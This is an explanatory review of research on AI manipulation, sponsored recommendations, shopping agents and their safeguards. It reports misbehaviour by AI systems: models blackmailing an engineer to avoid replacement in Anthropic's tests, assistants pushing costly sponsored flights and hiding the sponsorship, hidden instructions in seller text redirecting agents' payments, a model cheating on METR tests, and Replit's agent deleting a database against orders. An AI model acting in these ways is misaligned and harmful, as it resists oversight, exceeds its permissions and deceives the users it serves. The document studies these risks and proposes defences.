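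The tactics can also drive customers away. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, and that needy or coercive language had the largest effect. A system that optimises only for the next few messages would have reason to use all of these tactics. One that optimises over months would probably drop the pleading and the grabbing but might well keep "one more thing", which held people longest and drew the fewest negative replies.

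Users of real companions describe gentler pressure. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants reported that their companions ended every turn with another question. One student's companion sent him off to school but told him it wanted to hear all about his day that night. A good friend might say the same, so it is hard to tell whether this is manipulation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined companion apps for "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own interests. Its annotators recorded 100 cases in how the apps presented choices, including default settings that led users to lose time, money or privacy, which they found in every app. The annotators had few disagreements, and most were about the similar problem of when an attempt to engage users or make money becomes manipulative.

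### Blackmail in a simulated company

In all these experiments, someone had given the chatbot a persuasive goal or built it to keep people company. Anthropic tested whether a model would pressure a person without being asked to. According to the company's description, quoted by Willison in *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

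Anthropic later tested 16 models and concluded that the problem was not unique to its own. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models, in scenarios that included a conflict over the model's goals. Benjamin Wright, an Anthropic researcher, described the behaviour as models independently choosing harmful actions to achieve their goals.

Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, since the engineer would understand what the model was doing. A count of manipulative techniques could therefore miss it. The engineer was also fictional, so the tests measure the model's tendency to attempt blackmail but not whether a real person would give in.

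The main objection to the tests is that they are unrealistic. Few office inboxes contain both a plan to replace an AI system and proof that the person in charge of the plan is having an affair. This combination resembles the opening of a thriller, and a language model trained on many thrillers may resort to blackmail because such stories usually continue that way. The model may also detect that it is in a test. The 96% rate therefore applies to one carefully arranged situation and can't be used to estimate how often agents blackmail people at work.

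The objection is weaker as a reason to ignore the result. An agent that sends threatening emails because they fit the plot would do as much damage as one that had reasoned its way to them, and companies do give agents access to private correspondence. The tests can't show whether greater agency makes such behaviour more likely. To find out, researchers would need to keep the model and the emails it reads the same and vary its freedom to act, for example by letting one version send messages itself and requiring another to submit drafts to a person. Counting threats in the drafts as well as in the sent emails would show whether the freer version writes more threats or only has more chance to send them.

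## What changes when an agent recommends, chooses and buys for its user?

In the persuasion experiments, a person always made the final choice. An agentic recommender can make that choice for the user, so a seller may gain more by influencing the agent than by influencing the user. The company that runs the agent may also earn money from what the agent picks. Researchers have tested influence from both sellers and operating companies, mostly in simulated shops and booking sites, and found large effects on some models and almost none on others.

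### One purchase, step by step

*The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes an agentic recommender as a system that observes, plans, uses tools and checks its results, instead of scoring every item in a single pass. In one example, a user asks for a Mickey Mouse birthday party. The system asks about colours and diets, and the user answers "gluten free". Separate agents then look for cakes, decorations and party favours, another agent checks that everything fits together, and a last one ranks and presents the collection. When the user asks for a bigger cake and some balloons, the system revises the collection.

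Suppose that this system can also pay, and that the family eats gluten but one of the guests can't. The purchase might go as follows:

- **Storing preferences.** The agent records "gluten free". If it stores this as a lasting fact about the family instead of a requirement for one party, it may leave ordinary bread out of the weekly shop for months. When a feed guesses wrongly, the user sees an item she doesn't want. Here she would have to notice that something is missing.
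- **Searching.** The cake agent sends a query to some shops and gets back ten cakes out of several hundred. The user sees neither the query nor the other cakes. The company running the agent chooses which shops it can search, and sellers can write descriptions to match likely queries.
- **Comparing.** The agent drops the cakes that fail a requirement and weighs up the rest. A seller can influence this step with claims about quality or popularity, and the company can do so with an instruction to favour its partners.
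- **Explaining.** The agent presents one cake and its reasons. The user can judge whether the cake is suitable, but not whether the agent dropped a better one.
- **Buying.** If the agent pays without asking, the user may not see the cake until it arrives. If she keeps it, the agent may record the purchase as a preference and start its next search from there, which makes an early mistake harder to undo.

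Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that outdated memories can distort later rankings, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their pilot study compared using several agents with using a single language model call to predict a shopper's next purchase. For typical shoppers, the extra agents didn't help enough to justify using them. They helped mainly when a shopper's history was very varied.

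Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a Spotify position paper, that delegating to an agent works best when users can state their preferences in advance, software can check the outcome, and mistakes are minor or reversible. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon meets none. Buying a child's birthday cake falls in between, because an agent can check the ingredients but not whether the child will like it.

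### Advertising in assistants

The user wants a good product at a fair price, the seller wants the agent to pick its product, and the company running the agent may earn a commission or an advertising fee. Ordinary shopping sites have the same conflict of interest, but their customers can scroll past sponsored results.

Advertising has already reached the big assistants. According to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) in *Just Ask for a Table*, Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year. OpenAI has a clear motive to sell ads because most ChatGPT users don't pay. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly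 users and just over 50 million subscribers. By October 2026, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), US Senator Edward Markey had questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. Some ads now target AI agents themselves, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that supply agents with both tools and ads.

An assistant could sell advertisers influence over the wording of its answers, whereas a search engine sells positions on a page. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes letting brands bid on how strongly a model recommends them, with a term in the formula that discourages promotion when it makes the answer less useful. If a company adopted this proposal, users could no longer skip the ad, because they couldn't tell how much an advertiser's payment had strengthened the recommendation.

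Companies also have a reason not to disclose sponsorship. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which labeling a product as an ad lowered trust in the assistant, even when the user had asked for that product. Standard quality tests also might not reveal the influence of ads. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an early experiment in which telling a model to serve ads lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

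### Does the model favour the user or the sponsor?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested favoring airlines that paid the site a commission, but didn't require it. Each model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer. Larger models treated users better in some model families and worse in others.

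The models don't seem to have been calculating the site's profit. When Maier and colleagues repeated part of the study with GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A rich traveller can more easily afford the more expensive flight but gets almost nothing for the extra money, because the schedules were similar.

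In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the amount of reasoning. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But on average, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out at least 95% of the time, although it had favoured sponsors less than most models in the first experiment and almost never described the sponsored flight more flatteringly. Replies that leave out the sponsorship count as manipulation under the definitions that require only a hidden objective, even though the site never asked the models to conceal anything.

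The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model graded the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same set of replies from ten newer open models. The graders put the share that recommended the sponsored flight at 47%, 65% and 71%, and they disagreed even more about concealment. The researchers also wrote the sponsorship instructions, so the results show how models respond to such a prompt, not how ads work in ChatGPT or any other real assistant.

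Some sponsors' products could do serious harm. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, whose short-term, very high-interest loans are likely to make money troubles worse, and then had a user describe such troubles. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned these loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The test searched for keywords, so it would also count replies that warned against the loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that such cases made up less than 2%, but that sample is too small to be sure. Wu and colleagues found a lower but still high rate of 71% for GPT-5.1.

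### Can users protect themselves?

Maier and colleagues also tried adding short requests to the user's message. The most effective one asked for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable option. It reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models.

The request to pick the cheapest acceptable flight probably caused most of the reduction, although the paper's title credits the table. Making that request without a table reduced the rate to 2.4% in the open models. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser, without giving it a rule for choosing, reduced the rate only to 20.1%. Such a rule is easy to write for flights with similar schedules, but it would be much harder to write for a birthday cake, a sofa or a pension, where the cheapest acceptable option often isn't the best one.

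The site's operator had less success with GPT-4o, whose rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26% when it was told to act only in the customer's interest. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same kind of instruction often made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that wants a neutral assistant would probably do better to leave sponsorship out of the prompt than to add a reminder to be fair.

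### How sellers can influence an agent

Sellers write the product descriptions that an agent reads, though they usually can't change its instructions. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested how much a few added words could change a model's choice. The researchers built 200 test cases for each of three tasks: shopping, hiring and selecting research papers. In the shopping task, one product met all the user's requirements and each of the others missed one. They then added a claim about one of the inferior products, without changing the product itself, and recorded how often the model still picked the best one.

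The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model picked the best product, before and after the researchers added the claim.

| Claim added to an inferior product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of recent sales | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
| A prestigious brand | 86.5 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 84.0 |
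| A flash sale or low stock | 86.5 → 84.0 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 86.0 → 68.0 | 89.5 → 90.0 |

Popularity claims worked on every model, while urgency worked only on GPT-4o. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less reliable because its starting accuracy varies from 72% to 93.5% between tests, and because the paper reports a 24.5-point drop after the popularity claim although the accuracies before and after differ by 28.5 points.

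Sales figures can help an agent choose well in a real shop. Here, the agent wrongly let them outweigh a requirement the user had stated. It also had no way to check whether the claims were true.

The effect is larger when the options are closer in quality. In the hiring task, the best candidate normally met three criteria and the others met two. In that case, a claimed recommendation from an authority lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points. When the other candidates met only one criterion, none of the added claims changed its accuracy by more than half a point. Agents therefore seem easiest to sway when the wrong choice does the user the least harm. But many products on sale are nearly interchangeable, so a seller that won most of the close decisions could take a large share of the market.

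Microsoft researchers studied a whole market of agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with a language model acting for each. The customer's agent searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase with the formula

utility = value × fit − price

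where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If a meal costs $12 on average, it is worth $24 to the customer. An agent that finds it for $10 at a restaurant with the parking she asked for earns her $14. One that pays $8 at a restaurant without parking loses her $8.

More options made agents' choices worse, even though agents could in principle examine far more options than a person would. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

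Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't harm the customer, but Bansal and colleagues point out that businesses in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by lowering prices or improving service.

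The researchers then let some businesses use false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden text written as instructions to the agent. These tactics often worked on GPT-4o and two small open models, and the hidden instructions sometimes redirected all of their payments to the businesses that used them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Yet Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions, so resistance to sales tactics evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will compare prices.

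### The case for agents as protection

An agent working for the user could protect her from some of the manipulation described in earlier sections. It could read all the reviews, ignore a countdown clock and remove posts designed to provoke her. Many people in the companion-app experiment kept replying out of politeness after saying goodbye, but an agent sent to cancel a subscription could cancel it without continuing the conversation.

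Some evidence supports this. Three of the four models in Tang and colleagues' shopping test were barely affected by urgency as a sales technique. In the simulated market, leading models with an ordinary keyword search did better for their customers than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business that had the right items. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and describes several ways language models can detect fake reviews, fraudulent accounts and doctored product descriptions. One system, LoRec, uses a language model to estimate how likely each account is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious accounts less weight in training.

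The same survey explains why this protection is limited. Older recommenders relied mainly on records of who clicked or bought what, so changing a product's description had little effect on them. A system that understands text can spot a suspicious description, but a skilfully written description can also influence it. Agents may also have an equivalent of politeness, since the messages that were best at drawing them away from their goals in the stock-trading tests appealed to their training to be helpful.

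Websites also manipulate people through their design, for example with a pre-ticked box for travel insurance or a barely visible button for declining it. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues tested this, because both wrote all their tactics into descriptions. An agent that reads a page's code might notice a ticked box more reliably than a hurried person, while one that works from screenshots could miss it for the same reasons people do. Researchers could test this by having agents and people use an honest and a deceptive version of the same online shop, then comparing how many unwanted extras each group bought.

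Even a very capable agent protects its user only if it acts in her interest. A company could offer an assistant that blocks other firms' ads but favours the company's sponsors, and the user might trust its recommendations more because it had removed the obvious ads.

### Risks that researchers have predicted but not measured

The experiments measured how models respond to sponsors' instructions, sellers' claims and the order of offers. Several other risks are predictions from position papers. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect services to compete for agents' attention much as websites compete for search rankings, by inflating the data that agents read or publishing content designed to influence them. Results from simulated shops make this plausible, but the researchers wrote the misleading claims in those studies, so the results don't show how many real sellers make such claims.

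Abdollahpouri and colleagues also predict that sponsored placements will lose much of their value once people no longer look at the list. Advertisers would then have to pay to influence data such as ratings or service guarantees, and the data they influenced could be hard to tell apart from honest information about quality. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo add that one agent's error could spread to others working on the same task, and that agents could collude.

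We also don't yet know whether an agent with permission to pay would favour sponsors as often as the booking assistants did, because Wu and colleagues graded written replies, which a user could still read and reject. Researchers could test this with the same comparison as for blackmail, between an agent that acts freely and one that needs a person's approval.

Persistent memory errors would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could plant one false preference, such as the gluten-free diet, in an agent's memory and simulate a year of shopping. They could count how many purchases the error affects before the user corrects it, and test whether she corrects it sooner if the agent lists what it left out and why.

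## What can designers do about manipulation and inconsistency?

A feed that learns from engagement gets the same reward for a click whether the user always liked the item or the feed led her to like it. Researchers have proposed two ways to make training account for the difference. One is to penalise changes in the user, and the other is to remove the feed's reward for causing them. Other proposals rely on asking users what they want to become. Agents need further safeguards because they can spend money and delete files.

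### Estimating a feed's influence before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that a platform estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The platform first trains a neural network to infer a user's current preferences from her history, using records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what those people chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network learns by predicting choices. A formula converts the network's estimate of her preferences into a probability of choosing each item on offer, and training corrects the network according to what she actually chose.

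The network can then replace real users in a simulation. The new recommender offers some items, the network estimates the user's preferences, and the simulation draws a choice from the resulting probabilities. It adds this choice to her history and repeats the process. After simulating many histories, the platform can estimate how her preferences would change under the new recommender. Older feeds have already influenced existing users, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also train a network to infer from someone's later choices what she liked when she joined.

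The platform must then judge the predicted changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They choose some "safe shifts", which they are willing to trust, and measure how far the recommender's effect departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, and uₜ and sₜ are her preferences under the recommender and under the safe shift. The product of an item and a set of preferences is the item's value to someone with those preferences. E averages over possible outcomes, and Σₜ sums over the steps. The distance D is large when the user values the items she chooses much more than she would have valued the same items under the safe shift.

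They use two baselines. In the first, s stays at the user's initial preferences. In the second, s follows her "natural" preferences, meaning those she would develop if a recommender showed her random items. This is a stand-in for an ideal that nobody can observe, a user who could see all the available content and consider it for herself. In training, the recommender maximises

engagement − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(natural)

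where the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties.

The ten-step example shows how large a penalty has to be. The partisan plan earned 6.5 expected clicks and the neutral plan 5.0. The user's initial chance of clicking on a partisan item was 0.3, so ten of them are worth 3.0 by her initial preferences, and the partisan plan's distance is 6.5 − 3.0 = 3.5. The neutral plan doesn't change her preferences, so its distance is 0. With a penalty weight of ν, the partisan plan scores 6.5 − 3.5ν, which is less than the neutral plan's 5.0 if ν is above about 0.43.

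The natural baseline is more lenient in this case. Suppose a random feed would have alternated between neutral and partisan items, starting with a neutral one. The user's chance of clicking on a partisan item would have reached 0.7 by the last step, and ten partisan items would be worth 5.0 by her natural preferences. The distance is then only 1.5, and the partisan plan still beats the neutral one unless the weight is above 1.

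Neither calculation depends on the items being partisan. With the same probabilities, a feed that taught the user to enjoy chamber music would have received the same penalty. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts can be complete.

### What the penalty achieved in simulation

The researchers represented each simulated user's tastes as a point on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, especially those near 270, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. The table gives each policy's total engagement over ten steps, the value of the same choices as measured by each of the two baselines, and the sum of these three numbers.

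| Policy | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon policy drove users far from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The myopic policy did the same to a lesser degree. Judged by the sum, the unpenalized long-horizon policy was 35% worse than the myopic policy, which was 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon policy.

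The 40% figure partly reflects how the researchers measured the result, since they trained the penalised policy to increase this same sum. The 35% figure is more informative because it compares two policies that learned from engagement alone. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, which a company would probably not consider slight. The loss is only about 8% compared with the myopic policy, so the penalty would be easier to accept for a platform that doesn't yet plan ahead.

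These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used the neural network for training instead, the long-horizon policy's true score was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network's estimates still ranked the two policies correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than twice the true score, so a platform that relied on it would have underestimated that policy's harm.

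The estimates would be harder to make on a real platform. Half of the training histories came from a recommender that offered an even mix of content 80% of the time, which made the effect of a random feed easier to predict. The researchers also had to supply the formula that links preferences to choices. The network still worked with a moderately wrong formula, but its predictions got worse as the error grew. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate users, it can't show how often real ones do.

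### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty discourages a recommender from changing people at all. Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which allow a system to change people but stop it from gaining by doing so. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

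The paper illustrates the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective, training calculates the agent's reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

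The method is named after the paths in a causal diagram. Training counts an action's effects on the reward along permitted paths and ignores those that pass through the delicate part. A designer could get the same result here by penalising pushing, but would have to think of that penalty in advance. Writing a penalty for every bad way to change a person's opinions is much harder.

However, the objective doesn't protect the person in other ways. If he falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. In the ten-step example, a feed that planned as if the user's interest in partisan items would stay at 0.3 would always choose neutral ones. But if an election had already raised her interest above 0.5, the feed would show partisan items and strengthen that interest as a side effect.

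Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news environment, where a company repeatedly copies its best recommenders. They replaced the score that decided which ones to copy with an estimate of how many clicks each recommender would have received if users' interests had stayed the same, had developed under random recommendations, or had followed a simple assumed rule. All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% added training time. Users still became more loyal to the platform, which the researchers allowed because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service.

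This remedy is easy to apply in a simulation, where the program has exact information about users' interests and can calculate what those interests would have been. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't generally identify such effects beyond a single step. A platform would therefore need a model of its users much like the one Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained, with the same weaknesses. Its designers would also have to draw the causal diagram and decide which parts of a person count as delicate.

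Removing the incentive to manipulate users does little if serving them well changes them in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who is most interested in content that also happens to radicalise her. A feed that had no incentive to radicalise her would still show her that content.

### Asking users how they want to change

Neither method accounts for whether the user welcomes a change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that this makes both methods unsatisfactory. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A penalty on change would discourage a recipe app from helping him acquire the taste. Other people enjoy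 a film but wish they didn't, and an app that strengthened this taste would go against their meta-preferences.

Ashton and Franklin propose asking users for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could warn them before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it has recorded a taste for 1970s musicals, the user could confirm this or say that watching them was an exception.

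A recommender meant to serve people's considered wishes can hardly avoid asking these questions. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural data don't reveal which of their desires people endorse. For example, someone who clicks on gossip about a forgotten celebrity may wish she were less easily tempted, but her click looks the same as that of someone who enjoys gossip without regret.

But asking also influences people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering. For instance, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. A platform that wrote its own questions could word them to get the answers it preferred, without showing users any posts.

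People also answer questions on which they have no strong opinion, and a system can then give too much weight to a casual reply. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a study of people describing the feed they wanted, participants sometimes did this, and they often adopted or edited options the system had suggested. The paper recommends letting users mark answers as tentative and revise them after seeing examples. It also warns that people may ask for qualities that rarely occur together, so that even a feed that followed their instructions exactly would disappoint them.

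Agents that shop for people have the same difficulty. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested agents with simulated shoppers who didn't yet know what they wanted and formed preferences as the agent showed or asked them things. An agent could ask up to 20 questions, a limit based on how many questions people will tolerate. Leading models failed to help these shoppers develop their preferences, even though the simulation made this easy. One suitable action by the agent was enough to form a preference, and the shoppers never forgot it or changed their minds.

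Ranking a feed by stated preferences is the simplest version of this approach. When Milli and colleagues tried it with Twitter users, the feed contained less anger but also fewer posts from the other political side. Asking for stated preferences takes users some time and gives the platform far less data than clicks do. It also can't detect influence that has already succeeded. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that their own proposal has a similar weakness, because a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then get their consent to everything else. They report no experiment, so it is unclear how easily this could happen.

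### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's past, present or possible preferences a system should serve. They remove the practical difficulties by assuming designers know exactly how every action would change the person, but every rule still has a serious weakness.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
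| Those she has at each moment | The system turns her into someone easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | The system may do anything to her, provided she approves afterwards |
| Those she had at the start | She can't change her mind, and the system may make her miserable in pursuit of an old wish |
| Those she would have developed without the system | The system doesn't help her improve on that course, and may still change her in order to satisfy those preferences |
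| Those she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Those she has now, with no regard for the future | The system can still learn to serve clickbait, and it performs worse |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and serving it can lead her away from it |
| Every set she could come to have, all of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often the system can only do nothing |

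The sceptic whom a feed turns into a conspiracy theorist shows what is wrong with the first two rules. Serving his initial preferences would protect him only if he was a sceptic when he started using the system. If he already believed conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him, and if he came to doubt them, it would push him back toward believing them.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also make them unhappy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Without the system, he never tries. A system that serves his initial wish encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Using his natural preferences, the ones he would have had without the system, doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.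 Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider both the safe-shift penalty and path-specific objectives close to this natural-preferences rule.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose the last rule in the table themselves. A language tutor might satisfy it, since both the beginner and the fluent reader she becomes would prefer the lessons to no lessons. But the sceptic strongly objects to every conspiracy theory, so the rule forbids showing him any, however happy he would be as a believer. When people's possible selves disagree like this, often no action is acceptable to all of them. The researchers suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

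Designers probably can't solve the problem with a cleverer formula, because someone has to judge the content of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the rewards stay exactly the same, as it could if chamber music replaced partisan news in the ten-step example. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

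The same conflict arises in everyday instructions to AI agents. In another example from the paper, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. A designer could let her choose in advance how to cancel such an instruction, for example by having the change take effect the next day. This would protect her from a passing temptation but also make her wait when she had good reason to change her mind.

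### Testing an agent more than once

A developer can learn little about an agent's reliability from a single successful run. If an agent fails 10% of the time, it still has a 59% chance of completing five independent runs without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 successes in a row, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which is useful for comparing models but not nearly enough to show that an agent can safely pay bills.

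Running every long task thousands of times would be too expensive. Developers could concentrate on short sequences that end in a hard-to-undo action, such as a payment or a deletion, and repeat those in a simulated shop or a copy of a database. They should also vary the conditions, because cosmetic changes to a desktop made one agent less reliable in earlier tests. Some models that had kept to their goals drifted from them after continuing a weaker model's work, so some test runs should begin with another agent's unfinished and partly mistaken work.

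Repeating a test won't reveal a mistake that the test doesn't check for. An agent that always ignores the user's railcard will look consistent. A model may also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, or behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Developers would need to read some of the successful runs as well as the failures.

### Limits and confirmation

A developer can limit an agent's authority through its instructions or through the software around it. Instructions take almost no effort to add, and a strong system prompt nearly eliminated goal drift in the first stock-trading tests. But Replit's assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Limits enforced in software don't depend on how the model interprets them. For example, if a user only wants to compare washing machines, the agent doesn't need her card details, and it can't easily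 order one without them.

Limits make agents less useful. For example, an agent with a £100 budget has to stop when the right boots cost £98 and delivery costs £5. OpenAI has found it difficult to reduce "laziness" while keeping agents within their scope, which suggests that developers will be tempted to loosen such limits. Enforcement can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's supposedly offline research model reached a public chatbot. Training continued after the company's monitoring raised an alert, so alerts would be more useful if they stopped the agent automatically. A spending limit also doesn't prevent an agent from choosing a sponsor's inferior boots for £99.

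Asking for confirmation, as ChatGPT Agent does before checkout, leaves the last decision to the user. In a user study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies from an assistant and often preferred those that left them in control, for example by asking before acting. They also rejected suggestions that came at a bad moment, so frequent requests for confirmation could become irritating. The study did not measure whether confirmation prevented mistakes.

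A user whose agent asks for approval thirty times a day may start agreeing without reading the requests. Developers could measure this by planting errors, such as the wrong shoe size in one order out of twenty, and counting how many users notice. If most don't, the agent should probably ask only about actions with serious consequences.

An agent can also manipulate users when it asks for confirmation, because it usually writes the request. If it asks "Shall I book the best flight?", the user has no reason to refuse, even if a cheaper flight exists. If developers then train the agent on how often users approve, it will learn which descriptions get approved, much as the booking assistant learned to hide its errors. As a precaution, separate software could fill in the price, seller and refund terms directly from the checkout page. The request could also include the cheapest option the agent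 rejected and any commission the company would earn. The user would need a little more time to read it, and the company would lose some sponsored sales.

### Testing for manipulation with real people

Developers can easily count manipulative techniques in transcripts, but Google DeepMind's experiments found no consistent link between these counts and the effect on people. Measuring the effect requires recruiting participants. A developer would need about 2,000 people in each group to reliably detect a gap as small as the one between the 15% and 12% who donated in the policy studies, and would have to repeat the test for other topics and countries.

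The choice of comparison group matters as much as the number of participants. To isolate the effect of manipulation, a developer could compare the new model with one that argues for the same conclusion but states its aim and presents both sides of the evidence. A week later, the developer could tell participants who sponsored the advice and which claims were false, then ask whether they would make the same decision again. Asking only whether they liked the conversation would repeat OpenAI's mistake with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

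Even a large study could miss harm to a small minority. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to mislead the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. A study of 2,000 people would include about 40 such users, and their results would barely affect the average. Recruiting more of them would expose more vulnerable people to a model that might harm them. A developer could first use simulated users with many different traits to check whether the model treats some users differently, and involve real people only after removing the worst behaviour.

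The developer would also have to avoid training on the test. When Williams and colleagues filtered out the harmful conversations that a judge could recognise, the booking model learned to hide its errors more subtly. Training each new version until it passes the same manipulation test might produce a model that manipulates in ways the test doesn't measure. Keeping some of the topics and measures secret from the training team would reduce this risk, but would make failures harder to fix.

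## What do laws and company rules forbid or require?

Many of the safeguards in the previous section would reduce a company's engagement or sponsored sales, so some companies will probably adopt them only if the law requires it. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. Its AI Act bans manipulative AI only where significant harm is likely, which is hard to show for an ordinary feed or chatbot. Its consumer and platform laws require less proof, and a proposal from November 2026 would extend them to AI agents.

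### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act contains the ban. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
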